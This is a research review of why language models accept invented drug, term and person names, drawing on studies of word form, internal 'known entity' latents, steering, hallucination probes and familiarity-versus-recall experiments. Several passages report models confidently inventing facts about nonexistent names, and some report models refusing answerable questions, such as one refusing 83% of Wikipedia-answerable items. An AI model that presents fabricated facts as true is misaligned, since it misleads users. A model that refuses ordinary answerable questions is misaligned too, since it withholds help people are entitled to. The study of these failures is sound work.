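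In both tests, the ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, accepted names like dimicillin more often than names like dimiglimto. In the multiple-choice test, the larger models relied on the ending more than the 7-billion-parameter ones. Attaching an ending to an everyday word had a similar effect, and models tended to treat even *tablecillin* as a medicine. In the patient questions, OLMo 3 7B treated 39% of the names like dimicillin as real drugs, and about 55% of the actual drug names.

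This is the best evidence for the form view, because the two invented names differ only in their endings. A model that picks the antibiotic definition for dimicillin may just be guessing what such a name would mean, as a pharmacist might, without claiming to know the drug. But "non-existent drug" was among the options, and in the patient questions the models made medical claims unprompted. They also seldom hedged. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted a made-up drug of this kind, it expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of its answers.

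Mo and colleagues then asked how much of a model's response to a *real* drug comes from the ending. They compared the probability *p* of the right answer for the real name, for the real ending on a nonsense stem, and for a fully nonsense name:

affix score = (p(ampicillin) with the real stem replaced − p(nonsense)) / (p(ampicillin) − p(nonsense))

Suppose a model gives the antibiotic definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.6 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The affix score is then (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63. The stem score is calculated the same way, using a string that joins the real stem to a nonsense ending. If that string gets 0.2, the stem score is about 0.13. The remaining 0.25 depends on having the right stem and ending together, as one would expect if the model knows the particular drug.

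In the multiple-choice test, OLMo 3 7B depended mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and mainly on the whole name for 115. In the patient questions, the counts were 80 and 172. For many of the remaining drugs, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. A model can use the ending to decide what class a drug belongs to and still need the whole name to treat it as a particular medicine. The ending also mattered somewhat more for drugs that were rarer in OLMo's training text, but only in the multiple-choice test, where the rank correlation was a weak −0.21. This fits the possibility that models rely on a name's form when they have learned little about the drug.

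The researchers also traced the effect inside OLMo 3 7B. As the model processed a fully nonsense name, they replaced its internal state at one position with the state from a name with a real ending. Doing this at the name's last token in roughly layers 2 to 10 raised the probability of the definition that matches the ending. Using the state from a name with a real stem had a much weaker effect. How the tokenizer split the names did not explain how much the models relied on endings.

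A name doesn't need a drug-like ending to pass for a drug, however. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could spot fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues cite the study as finding that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Few Pokémon names end like drug names, and the famous ones appear often in web text, alongside many facts unrelated to medicine. Perhaps the list itself misled the models, since every item on a medication list is supposed to be a drug.

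### Which invented names get the most answers

If models go by form, the more natural-looking of PhantomBench's names should draw more hallucinations. Jung and Gonen tested this with 28 answers per name, from seven open models and four types of question. They compared the share of hallucinated answers with several properties of the name:

- **Log-probability**, which is higher for a string that a language model finds more predictable, had a rank correlation of 0.19 with hallucination.
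- The surprisal of the least expected word boundary had a correlation of −0.20. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so names with a jarring join between two words drew fewer hallucinations.
- Similarity to the real term or name behind the invented one had a correlation of 0.21.

All three correlations pointed the same way in each of the seven models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small. With a correlation of 0.2, each property accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in how the names rank.

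The true influence of plausibility could be larger than that. Jung and Gonen built every name to look plausible, so plausibility varied too little to explain much of the difference between names. Adding implausible names like Zxqvort would probably raise the correlations. Each name's rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 28 answers, which weakens any correlation with it.

A more serious difficulty is that a higher log-probability can reflect exposure to a name's parts, or knowledge of them, as well as form. The invented term "urodynamic carotid stenosis", for example, contains "carotid stenosis", a common medical phrase for a narrowed artery in the neck. Those two words are predictable to a model because they often appear together in its training text, and the model has also learned a lot about the condition. Research on human readers uses neighborhood measures to isolate how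 close a spelling is to those of real words, but none of the properties that Jung and Gonen tested does this.

### Answers about something else

The correlation with similarity to the source may instead reflect silent substitution, in which a model answers about a similarly named real thing without mentioning the switch. In Jung and Gonen's example, a model treated the invented "deathinducing excitation" as the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins that starts the self-destruction of a cell. The whole answer may then be true of the protein complex, but the model has misidentified the term, much as a hurried reader might take SLEAT for *sleet*.

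To see how much this inflated their results, Jung and Gonen looked for hallucinated answers that did not repeat the queried name exactly. They found 3,656, and in half of these the model's form differed from the original by no more than a fifth of its length. Only 327 of those contained a form that occurs in Dolma. Counting all 327 as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by 0.45 percentage points.

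That correction covers only near-identical spellings. Jung and Gonen examined 50 of the names by hand and found that the model had respelled the same concept in 25 cases and switched to a different one in 20. They did not measure how often models switch to real things with less similar names, because their method could not reliably identify such answers.

Models can also repeat an invented name correctly but attach facts about something else to it. Mo and colleagues checked 70 answers that treated made-up drugs as real. In 31% of them, every claim could be traced to real drugs, and another 47% mixed such claims with fabricated ones. Often the model presented the invented drug as another name for a real one. Models also attached other drugs' facts to obscure real drugs. OLMo 3 7B described seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, using the targets and trial results of other drugs that end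 in *-ciclib*.

Silent substitution therefore complicates the form view without refuting it. A name's form seems to determine which stored facts the model retrieves, but those facts are about similar names. A model that works this way uses both form and knowledge, and everything in its false answer about Clutterine could be true of real drugs.

### Letters or familiar parts

PhantomBench has two broad kinds of invented names. Some, like Clutterine, fuse fragments into a new word, while others string together whole words the model has seen before. Comparing the two gives some idea of whether models respond to wordlike spelling or to familiar parts. The table averages Jung and Gonen's results across the six core models and three medical sources.

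| Source of the seed terms | Examples of invented terms | Exists? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMNSRS | Clutterine, Airsicol | 10% | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| MeDAL | levamisole dermatitis, urodynamic carotid stenosis | 16% | 37% | 19% | 26% |
| NCBI-disease | hemophilia lymphoma, myelopathy carcinomas | 22% | 47% | 21% | 28% |

All six models were more likely to say that a term existed, and to explain its meaning, when it came from MeDAL than when it came from UMNSRS. Familiar whole words apparently influence the models more than a wordlike spelling does. The difference almost disappeared on questions about dates, where four of the six models hallucinated slightly more on the fused UMNSRS words.

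This suggests that whole words matter partly because a model can build an answer from them. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can explain "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. That reading is sensible, and a doctor might offer it too, but it counts as a hallucination unless the model expresses doubt. The phrase would not help a model answer a question about a date. The comparison is also loose, because the sources differ in subject matter and length as well as in kind, and only 302 of the invented terms come from UMNSRS.

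In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference when they tested 13 models on two sets of invented names. For the first, they made 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real species and drugs. For the second, they had language models generate 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and used a web search to exclude any that existed. A judge model then classified each answer by whether it treated the name as real.

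GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names recombined from real parts but only 19% of the freely invented ones. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60% and 13%. The pattern also held for Llama 3.1 405B, which accepted the fewest names (11% and 2%). The five models for which Bang and colleagues compare the two sets in detail were about three to five times as likely to accept a recombined name as an invented one.

The names in both sets are well formed, so wordlikeness does not obviously explain the gap, but familiar parts do. Subject matter could also explain it. People would not usually expect a model to know every café in a city, but a Latin species name suggests an entry in a catalog. An invented species name can also contain the name of a real genus, in which case the model may know true things about the animal's supposed relatives.

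GPT-4o can judge how wordlike a string is, though less consistently than people do. In *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques*, Vitevitch (2025) asked it to rate how much 60 short nonsense words sounded like English, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings rose with phonotactic probability, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with about 0.55 for human listeners who rated the same words. These ratings don't show whether GPT-4o uses wordlikeness when it isn't asked about it.

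### Names that models turn down

Most of the models that Jung and Gonen compared abstained more often on invented names than on common real ones, whereas a model that judged only by form should treat a plausible invented name like any other plausible name. These models treated rare real names more like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare names and at 0.31 with the rate for common names.

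The form view predicts that models will treat rare and invented names similarly if the two look alike, and two human raters found them about equally plausible. But the other views predict the same similarity, because a model has little exposure to rare names and holds few facts about them. The contrast with common names is more informative, because unless common names also look more typical of their kind, models must be using something other than form to recognize them as real.

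Low hallucination rates do not show that a model can tell real names from invented ones, because the most cautious core models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained comparatively often on common real names. Bang and colleagues found the same tendency using questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of those questions and accepted 13% of the invented names, while Mistral Nemo refused 1% and accepted 83%. The relationship is not exact, since Claude 3 Haiku refused 64% of the answerable questions and still accepted 40% of the invented names.

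Some stronger models reject almost all plausible invented names when the prompt gives them an easy way to do so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 fabricated microbe names, allowing the answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names, Grok 4 rejected 96% and GPT-5 nano 99.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 8%. These results show that the stronger models do not treat a name as familiar just because it is in the style of a real species name. Without a comparison with real species, however, the results are not evidence of knowledge.

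In June 2024, Vitevitch asked GPT-4o to define 52 words from a dictionary of extinct English. He avoided words whose parts give away the meaning and, where possible, chose ones with regular English spelling. GPT-4o defined 36 correctly, including, it seems, many that a modern English speaker would take for nonsense. It declined to define 11 and defined 5 incorrectly.

Form cannot explain GPT-4o's 36 correct definitions, because the spelling of these words does not reveal their meaning. The words it declined to define also had not gone out of fashion earlier than the ones it knew. Among the words with usage data, use in books peaked around 1869 on average for the declined words and around 1855 for the correctly defined ones.

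GPT-4o's errors show the influence of form most clearly. It took *zoldering*, an old insult, for something to do with attics, because *zolder* is Dutch for "attic". It defined *flothery* as "light, airy, or fluffy", which would suit a blend of *froth* and *fluff*, but the word meant slovenly while trying to look showy. In this small test, however, GPT-4o usually declined to define English-looking words it did not know. Of the 16 words it failed to define correctly, it declined to define more than twice as many as it defined wrongly.

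## The view that models detect whether they hold facts

According to the second view, a model detects whether its weights contain facts about the person or thing named, and answers or declines accordingly. Researchers have found such a signal inside several models, and changing it changes the models' answers. GPT-4o also usually declined to define archaic words it didn't know, although many of them look like ordinary English, so it must have used something other than their form.

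### Latents for known and unknown names

A model's internal state at one token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each state as a sum of a few fixed directions, drawn from a very large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

Here x is the state, each d is a direction, each a is the amount of that direction in the state, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the number of directions in use, so for any one token almost every a is zero. The few nonzero ones often correspond to something a person can name, such as positive sentiment. Researchers call each a, together with its direction, a latent.

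Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents that track whether Gemma 2 knows about something. They took 34,734 basketball players, movies, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences about them, for example with a movie's director or a player's birthplace. They labeled each one "known" or "unknown" by what the model could recall, not by how famous it was. They then counted how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. A latent that was active for 80% of the known movies and 10% of the unknown ones would score 0.7 for movies. They chose one latent for known names and another for unknown names, each time taking the one with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so that it would work for all of them. The most general latents were in the middle layers.

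In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later tested this pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B on 800 names not used in the search. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75.

Some of the published examples are hard to explain by form. The known-entity latent was active for "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent was active for "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are equally plausible titles. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended:

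| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-entity latent | Songs that activated the known-entity latent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

These are real titles that presumably look like other titles, so a signal based on form should have treated most of them as known. The unknown-entity latent still missed almost half of them in the Gemma models. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training text.

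### Changing the signal

If the model uses these latents, changing them should change its answers. Ferrando and colleagues tested this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by steering it, which here meant adding a large amount of the unknown-entity direction to its internal state. They added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The unaltered model refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities, and the steered model refused almost all of them. The steered model also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to this direction, refusals fell sharply.

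Steering with the known-entity direction had the opposite but weaker effect. The model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but invented an answer when steered. Overall, refusals fell only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it learned to act as a chat assistant. The signal therefore seems to exist before a model learns to refuse, and later training apparently connects it to refusal.

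Ferrando and colleagues also found that the known-entity and unknown-entity directions affect recall. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B retrieve attributes of a named entity, such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it. In the 2B model, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to names significantly more than nine of ten random latents did, but in the 9B model it reduced attention significantly more than just one of ten did.

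This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of the feeling of knowing, in which familiarity determines whether a person searches memory. A signal that controls whether the model fetches attributes cannot depend on the attributes it then fetches, but it could depend on facts that earlier layers have already added to the name's internal state.

Steering shows less about ordinary behavior than it seems to, however, because it pushes the latent far outside its normal range. Che and Li reproduced the main effect on 400 questions, with abstentions rising from 33% to 79% (92% under the original study's simpler scoring rule). But steering raised the unknown-entity latent to about 118, and it never exceeded 32 on 400 similar questions without steering. When Che and Li set the latent to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, at the last token of the name, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage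 points, which could be chance. Setting it to 118 at the same token raised them by 12 points.

They also swapped latent values between matched questions. Replacing the unknown-entity latent's value on a known name with its value on an unknown name reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstentions. Swapping the known-entity latent's value reproduced no more than that, and neither result differed reliably from zero.

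A single latent may be too narrow, since the model could spread the same information over many of them. Che and Li therefore computed one direction from the average difference between the internal states for known and unknown names, and swapped values along that:

| Model | Share of the difference reproduced in known names | Share removed from unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
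| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the unknown value was nearly enough to make the model abstain as it does on unknown names, but removing it from unknown names made little difference. Other mechanisms may also produce the refusal, or later layers may compensate for the removal. Either way, the state at the name affects whether the model answers, and the two published latents account for little of that effect.

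Two other studies that Che and Li cite also found limits to steering. *Perfect detection, failed control* (Galeone and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction used to detect fabricated names can differ from the one that steers refusals. Vicentino (2026) found that steering one feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration, although removing several features together increased hallucinations.

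### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Anthropic's researchers built an approximate copy of the model from interpretable features, which are similar to latents. They traced how the features activated and suppressed one another on a single prompt, then tested the result by changing features in the original model.

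In one test, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. When the prompt was plain text to continue, Haiku wrote that he plays pickleball. In a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the chat reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any chat switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. A group of "unknown name" features adds to the effect, and it also seems to switch on whenever any name appears.

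For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku produced an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes output replies such as "Underspecified".

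On this account, a model declines to answer unless something marks the name as known, so it doesn't have to detect that a name is unknown. This would explain why a model can answer questions about a plausible invented name. "Levamisole dermatitis" contains the name of a real drug, and features for that drug might be enough to stop the model from declining, although nobody seems to have traced this.

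*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction associated with refusals broke down into features for apology, hedging and polite phrasing, and that no feature marked a made-up answer. This is compatible with the view that hallucination is a failure to decline, which doesn't require a feature for made-up answers.

The evidence for the circuit has gaps. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Not all models decline by default, either. When Li and Shi asked 36 models about people, the models often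 refused for little-known groups and almost never for universally known ones, but some models always wrote a confident biography.

### A known name with a missing fact

One of Haiku's errors also suggests what the signal tracks. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and the known-answer features were inactive.

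The model has facts about Karpathy, including his field, so the signal correctly marked him as someone the model knows about. But the signal didn't stop the model from answering when it lacked the particular fact it was asked for. If the signal is a check, it seems to test whether the model knows about the person, not whether it can answer the question.

Models may have another signal that bears more directly on this question. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the last token before the answer in an older model, Gemma 2B, and found a latent whose activity predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same latent is active in sentences about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

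### Invented names in long answers

So far the name has come from the user, but a model can also invent names while writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented people, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet used web searches to label the entities in thousands of long answers as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels from the model's internal state at each token.

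For Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a linear probe combined with small trained changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing linear probes with small neural networks.

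These probes are still far from reliable. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities, the best ones catch about 70% of the invented ones. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. In a test, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Probes trained in one model also worked on text that another model had written, with AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A model reading another model's invented citation must be reacting to the text, not to its own act of invention, and one likely reason is that it doesn't recognize the name. Larger models made better detectors, as expected if detection depends on what a model has learned, but their probes also had more adjustable parameters, which may explain part of the advantage.

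Recognizing names cannot be the whole explanation, because the same probes detected wrong answers to math problems, and those answers do not normally contain names. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on these problems were 0.86 to 0.88.

### Wrong answers that draw on real associations

Haiku's error about Karpathy is a common type. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of hallucination in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* If a model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her name, and they call this an unassociated hallucination. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it draws on a real connection between Obama and the city, and they call this an associated hallucination.

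To distinguish associated from unassociated hallucinations, they blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

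Inside the model, associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers. The internal state for the name was about equally strong for both, and up to about 5% weaker for unassociated hallucinations. Distorting that state changed the model's predictions a great deal for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated ones. The labelling rule guarantees that associated hallucinations rely on attention to the name, but it doesn't guarantee these other similarities.

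Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various measures separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The internal state evidently indicates whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the name, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. This supports a weaker form of the knowledge view, in which the model detects that it holds *associations* with a name. These could include a loose association between Obama and Chicago as well as the fact that he lived there.

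Training a model to refuse has the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined almost 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained to decline questions that had led to associated hallucinations instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

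An association can even lead a model to answer a question about somebody it has never encountered. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that models trained on data with stronger spurious correlations refused questions about unknown individuals less often and hallucinated more.

### What sets the signal

Ferrando and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that the latents show "that models can have self-knowledge", but in the paper itself they say only that the results suggest it. Steering cannot establish whether models do, because it overrides the signal's value regardless of what normally determines it.

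The last row of the table above suggests that a probe on the name may instead be detecting the subject's popularity. Popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by Wikipedia page views, separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers almost as well as the probe (0.87 against 0.91). For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 5% were correct. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 52%.

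Ferrando and colleagues' known names must also be more popular than their unknown ones, since the players and movies that a small model can describe are mostly famous. A latent that measured only how often a name occurred in training would therefore separate the known names from the unknown ones. It would be active for "Yellow Submarine" and inactive for "Turquoise Submarine" and for songs that came out after training. Comparing obscure real names with invented ones, as Brzezinka did, reduces this difference in popularity.

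Ferrando and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the latents respond to how predictable a token is from the text before it. "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", while the end of an unfamiliar name is not. In a large sample of web text, the correlation between the latents' activity and the token's probability was no more than 0.07 in any of the three models.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the latents are inactive on nearly all tokens. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of them. Even if it were either on or off, and the tokens it marks were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The measured value was 0.067. The correlation for the unknown-entity latent in the same model was zero, which is clearer evidence against the explanation.

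Che and Li came closer to separating exposure from knowledge by using two names for the same thing. They put 500 questions to Gemma 2 2B, once with a common name and once with a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. With the common names, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher and the known-entity latent was more active. The weights contain the same facts whichever name the question uses, so the latent's activation cannot depend only on which facts are stored.

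The latent might instead track which facts the model can reach from that particular name. A supporter of the knowledge view could accept this, because the model may never have learned that BFP4F is the same game. But the latent does not seem to help the model reach those facts. When Che and Li copied its value from the common name to the rare one, accuracy did not improve. Copying the whole internal state at the same token recovered nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

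## The view that familiarity and factual recall are separate

Che and Li's test with aliases suggests that the known-entity signal does not itself help a model recall facts. Perhaps a name becomes familiar to a model simply by appearing often in its training text, and recalling facts about the named entity is a separate process that can fail on its own. A small model could then recognize a famous footballer's name but get facts about his career wrong.

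In its weaker form, this view holds that a model can find a name familiar without being able to produce correct facts about it. In its stronger form, it holds that exposure is enough to make a name familiar even if the model has learned nothing about its bearer, just as people in Reder and colleagues' work found nonsense strings familiar after studying them. Experiments on language models support the weaker form well but hardly test the stronger one.

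### Famous, obscure and invented names

The main evidence is Brzezinka's July 2026 study of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. It tested four versions, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. Each question asked for one sentence saying who the person was or what the place was.

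Brzezinka's idea was that a known name would concentrate activity in a few neurons of an MLP block, while an unknown name would spread it over many. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares, Σᵢ pᵢ². Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons. If four neurons are equally active, each share is 0.25, the IPR is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one neuron has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective number is only about 1.06. A second measure, the entropy of the same shares, also rises as activity spreads out. Neither measure has to learn from labeled examples. Brzezinka took both at the last token of the question, a few tokens after the name, where the spelling of the name should have less direct influence.

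In every category and every model, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Picking the best layer and measure inflates this score, so Brzezinka repeated the whole procedure on athletes with randomly shuffled labels, and 95% of those runs scored below about 0.71. Guessing by token count scored no higher than 0.68 on athletes. Probes trained on one category also worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model, so the signal is not specific to sport.

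The models' answers about the same famous athletes were much weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 graded five answers per athlete, once strictly and once leniently. The lenient standard allowed omissions but required the right person and sport and no major invented achievement.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous vs. invented | AUROC, famous vs. obscure | All five answers right, strict (of 42) | All five right, lenient | At least three right, lenient |
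|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

The smallest model's internal activity distinguished famous athletes from the rest almost perfectly, but the model described none of them correctly all five times. In a typical error, it credited Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

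However, the lenient counts show that the three larger models usually identified these athletes correctly, even when they added false details, so the athletes are not examples of familiarity without any knowledge. The strict counts also somewhat understate what the models could recall, because the strict grader made no allowance for answers cut short by the 64-token limit.

### What the obscure names rule out

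The Bielik models separated famous from obscure real names with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 across the four categories. Wordlikeness alone should not make this possible, because a lower-league footballer's name looks as Polish as Lewandowski's. The familiarity signal therefore cannot be just a reaction to something odd about invented names.

Brzezinka's results from a second model family strengthen this conclusion. The same questions were put to two versions of Google's Gemma 4, which does not specialize in Polish. For cities and writers, the measures still separated famous from invented names, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00. For athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland, the AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.87. Since both families were given the same strings, the difference probably comes from what each had learned, although their tokenizers also differ.

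Comparing obscure names with famous ones cannot show whether the signal reflects exposure or knowledge, because texts mention Lewandowski far more often than they mention a lower-league player and also contain far more facts about him.

A name's form may also contribute to the familiarity signal. The models should have almost no information about either the obscure athletes or the invented ones, yet the activity measures separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, and a trained probe reached 0.82 to 0.91. The 0.70 came from the 1.5B model and is about what shuffled labels can produce, but the two largest models scored above 0.80. Brzezinka treats these figures as an upper limit on the influence of spelling and plausibility, because some of the obscure athletes may have appeared in the training data. The signal is still a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar name is real.

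### One quantity or two

As the Bielik models get larger, their answers improve but the familiarity signal stays near its maximum. Brzezinka argues that the two therefore cannot reflect a single underlying quantity, but they could if familiarity required less of it than recall does. For example, training might give each name a strength, with familiarity requiring a strength of 1 and reliable recall of facts requiring 5. If famous names had a strength of 3 in a small model and 6 in a large one, they would be familiar to both models, but only the large one would answer correctly. Brzezinka concedes that telling famous names from invented ones is too easy a task to show whether familiarity keeps growing.

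A better test is whether, within one model, the signal predicts which famous athletes the model describes correctly. If familiarity and recall depended on a single strength, the model would give its best answers about the athletes most familiar to it. Brzezinka found no consistent relationship. Where there were enough right and wrong answers to compare, the better activity measure had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78, which could be due to chance in a sample of 42. A trained probe had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.93. This is only weak evidence for two separate processes, because a moderate relationship would be hard to detect among so few athletes, all of them famous.

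Academic papers provide a larger sample with a full range of fame, from uncited papers to some with more than 4,000 citations. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight fields and asked who wrote them. They compared each model's list of authors with the true list. The error score is the share of distinct names across both lists that appear in only one. If the true authors are A, B and C and the model gives A and D, three of the four names appear in only one list, so the error is 0.75.

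Zhong and colleagues also read the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen, these states explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of a paper's citation count, while the words of the title explained 13%. The states evidently reflect how well known the particular paper is, not just how popular its subject is.

They then sorted the papers by the fame they had decoded from these states. Qwen's average error was 0.99 for the lowest-ranked tenth and still 0.84 for the highest-ranked tenth, which averaged about 2,400 citations. Familiarity and recall rise together, as they would if both reflected a single strength, but recall is poor even where familiarity is strongest. Still, the two are probably not independent. When Zhong and colleagues suppressed a direction that distinguishes correctly attributed papers from the others,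 the models made more errors on papers they had previously got right.

### Words that a first letter brings back

Both studies measured knowledge by what a model produced, but a model may hold facts that it fails to produce. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia et al., November 2026) examines such failures more closely by giving models definitions and asking for the words. When the definition described the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It could still pick the correct word, "unilateralism", out of four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when told that the answer began with *u*. In another 20 attempts without the letter, it failed every time.

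Across all six models, the models produced the English word in 62% of such failures when given the correct first letter, compared with 11% when they retried without a hint and 5% when given a wrong first letter. The correct letter must therefore do more than make the model try a different answer.

The model might still be working out an answer from the definition and the letter instead of recalling a word. To test this, Xia and colleagues gave the same kind of hint for pseudowords. The models produced none of them in 1,600 English cases, as expected, since the prompt asked for a real word. A more demanding test used decoys, real words that partly fit the definition but are not the answer. Models produced the decoy for 14–21% of the English definitions when given its first letter, and the true answer for 53–73% of the same definitions when given that answer's first letter.

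This gap is partly because the true answer fits the definition better. When Xia and colleagues compared only answers and decoys that fit about equally well, the rates were 62% and 33%, but only 44 definitions qualified. They accept that the models may be searching their vocabulary for a word that fits both the definition and the letter. In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the true answer's advantage over equally fitting decoys disappeared.

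These failures also run in the opposite direction from those in the Bielik study. The models had the meaning and could not find the word, whereas someone who asks about a name supplies the word and wants the facts. The four models tested in reverse correctly defined 73–81% of the English words that they had recognized but failed to name. They had mostly failed to recall words whose meanings they knew, which supports only the weaker form of the view.

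The results may not apply to names either, because Xia and colleagues excluded proper nouns. The first-letter hint also barely helped with 300 questions about world capitals, chemical elements and multiplication. With the hint, models produced 2.0% of the answers they had recognized but failed to produce, compared with 1.3% with a wrong hint.

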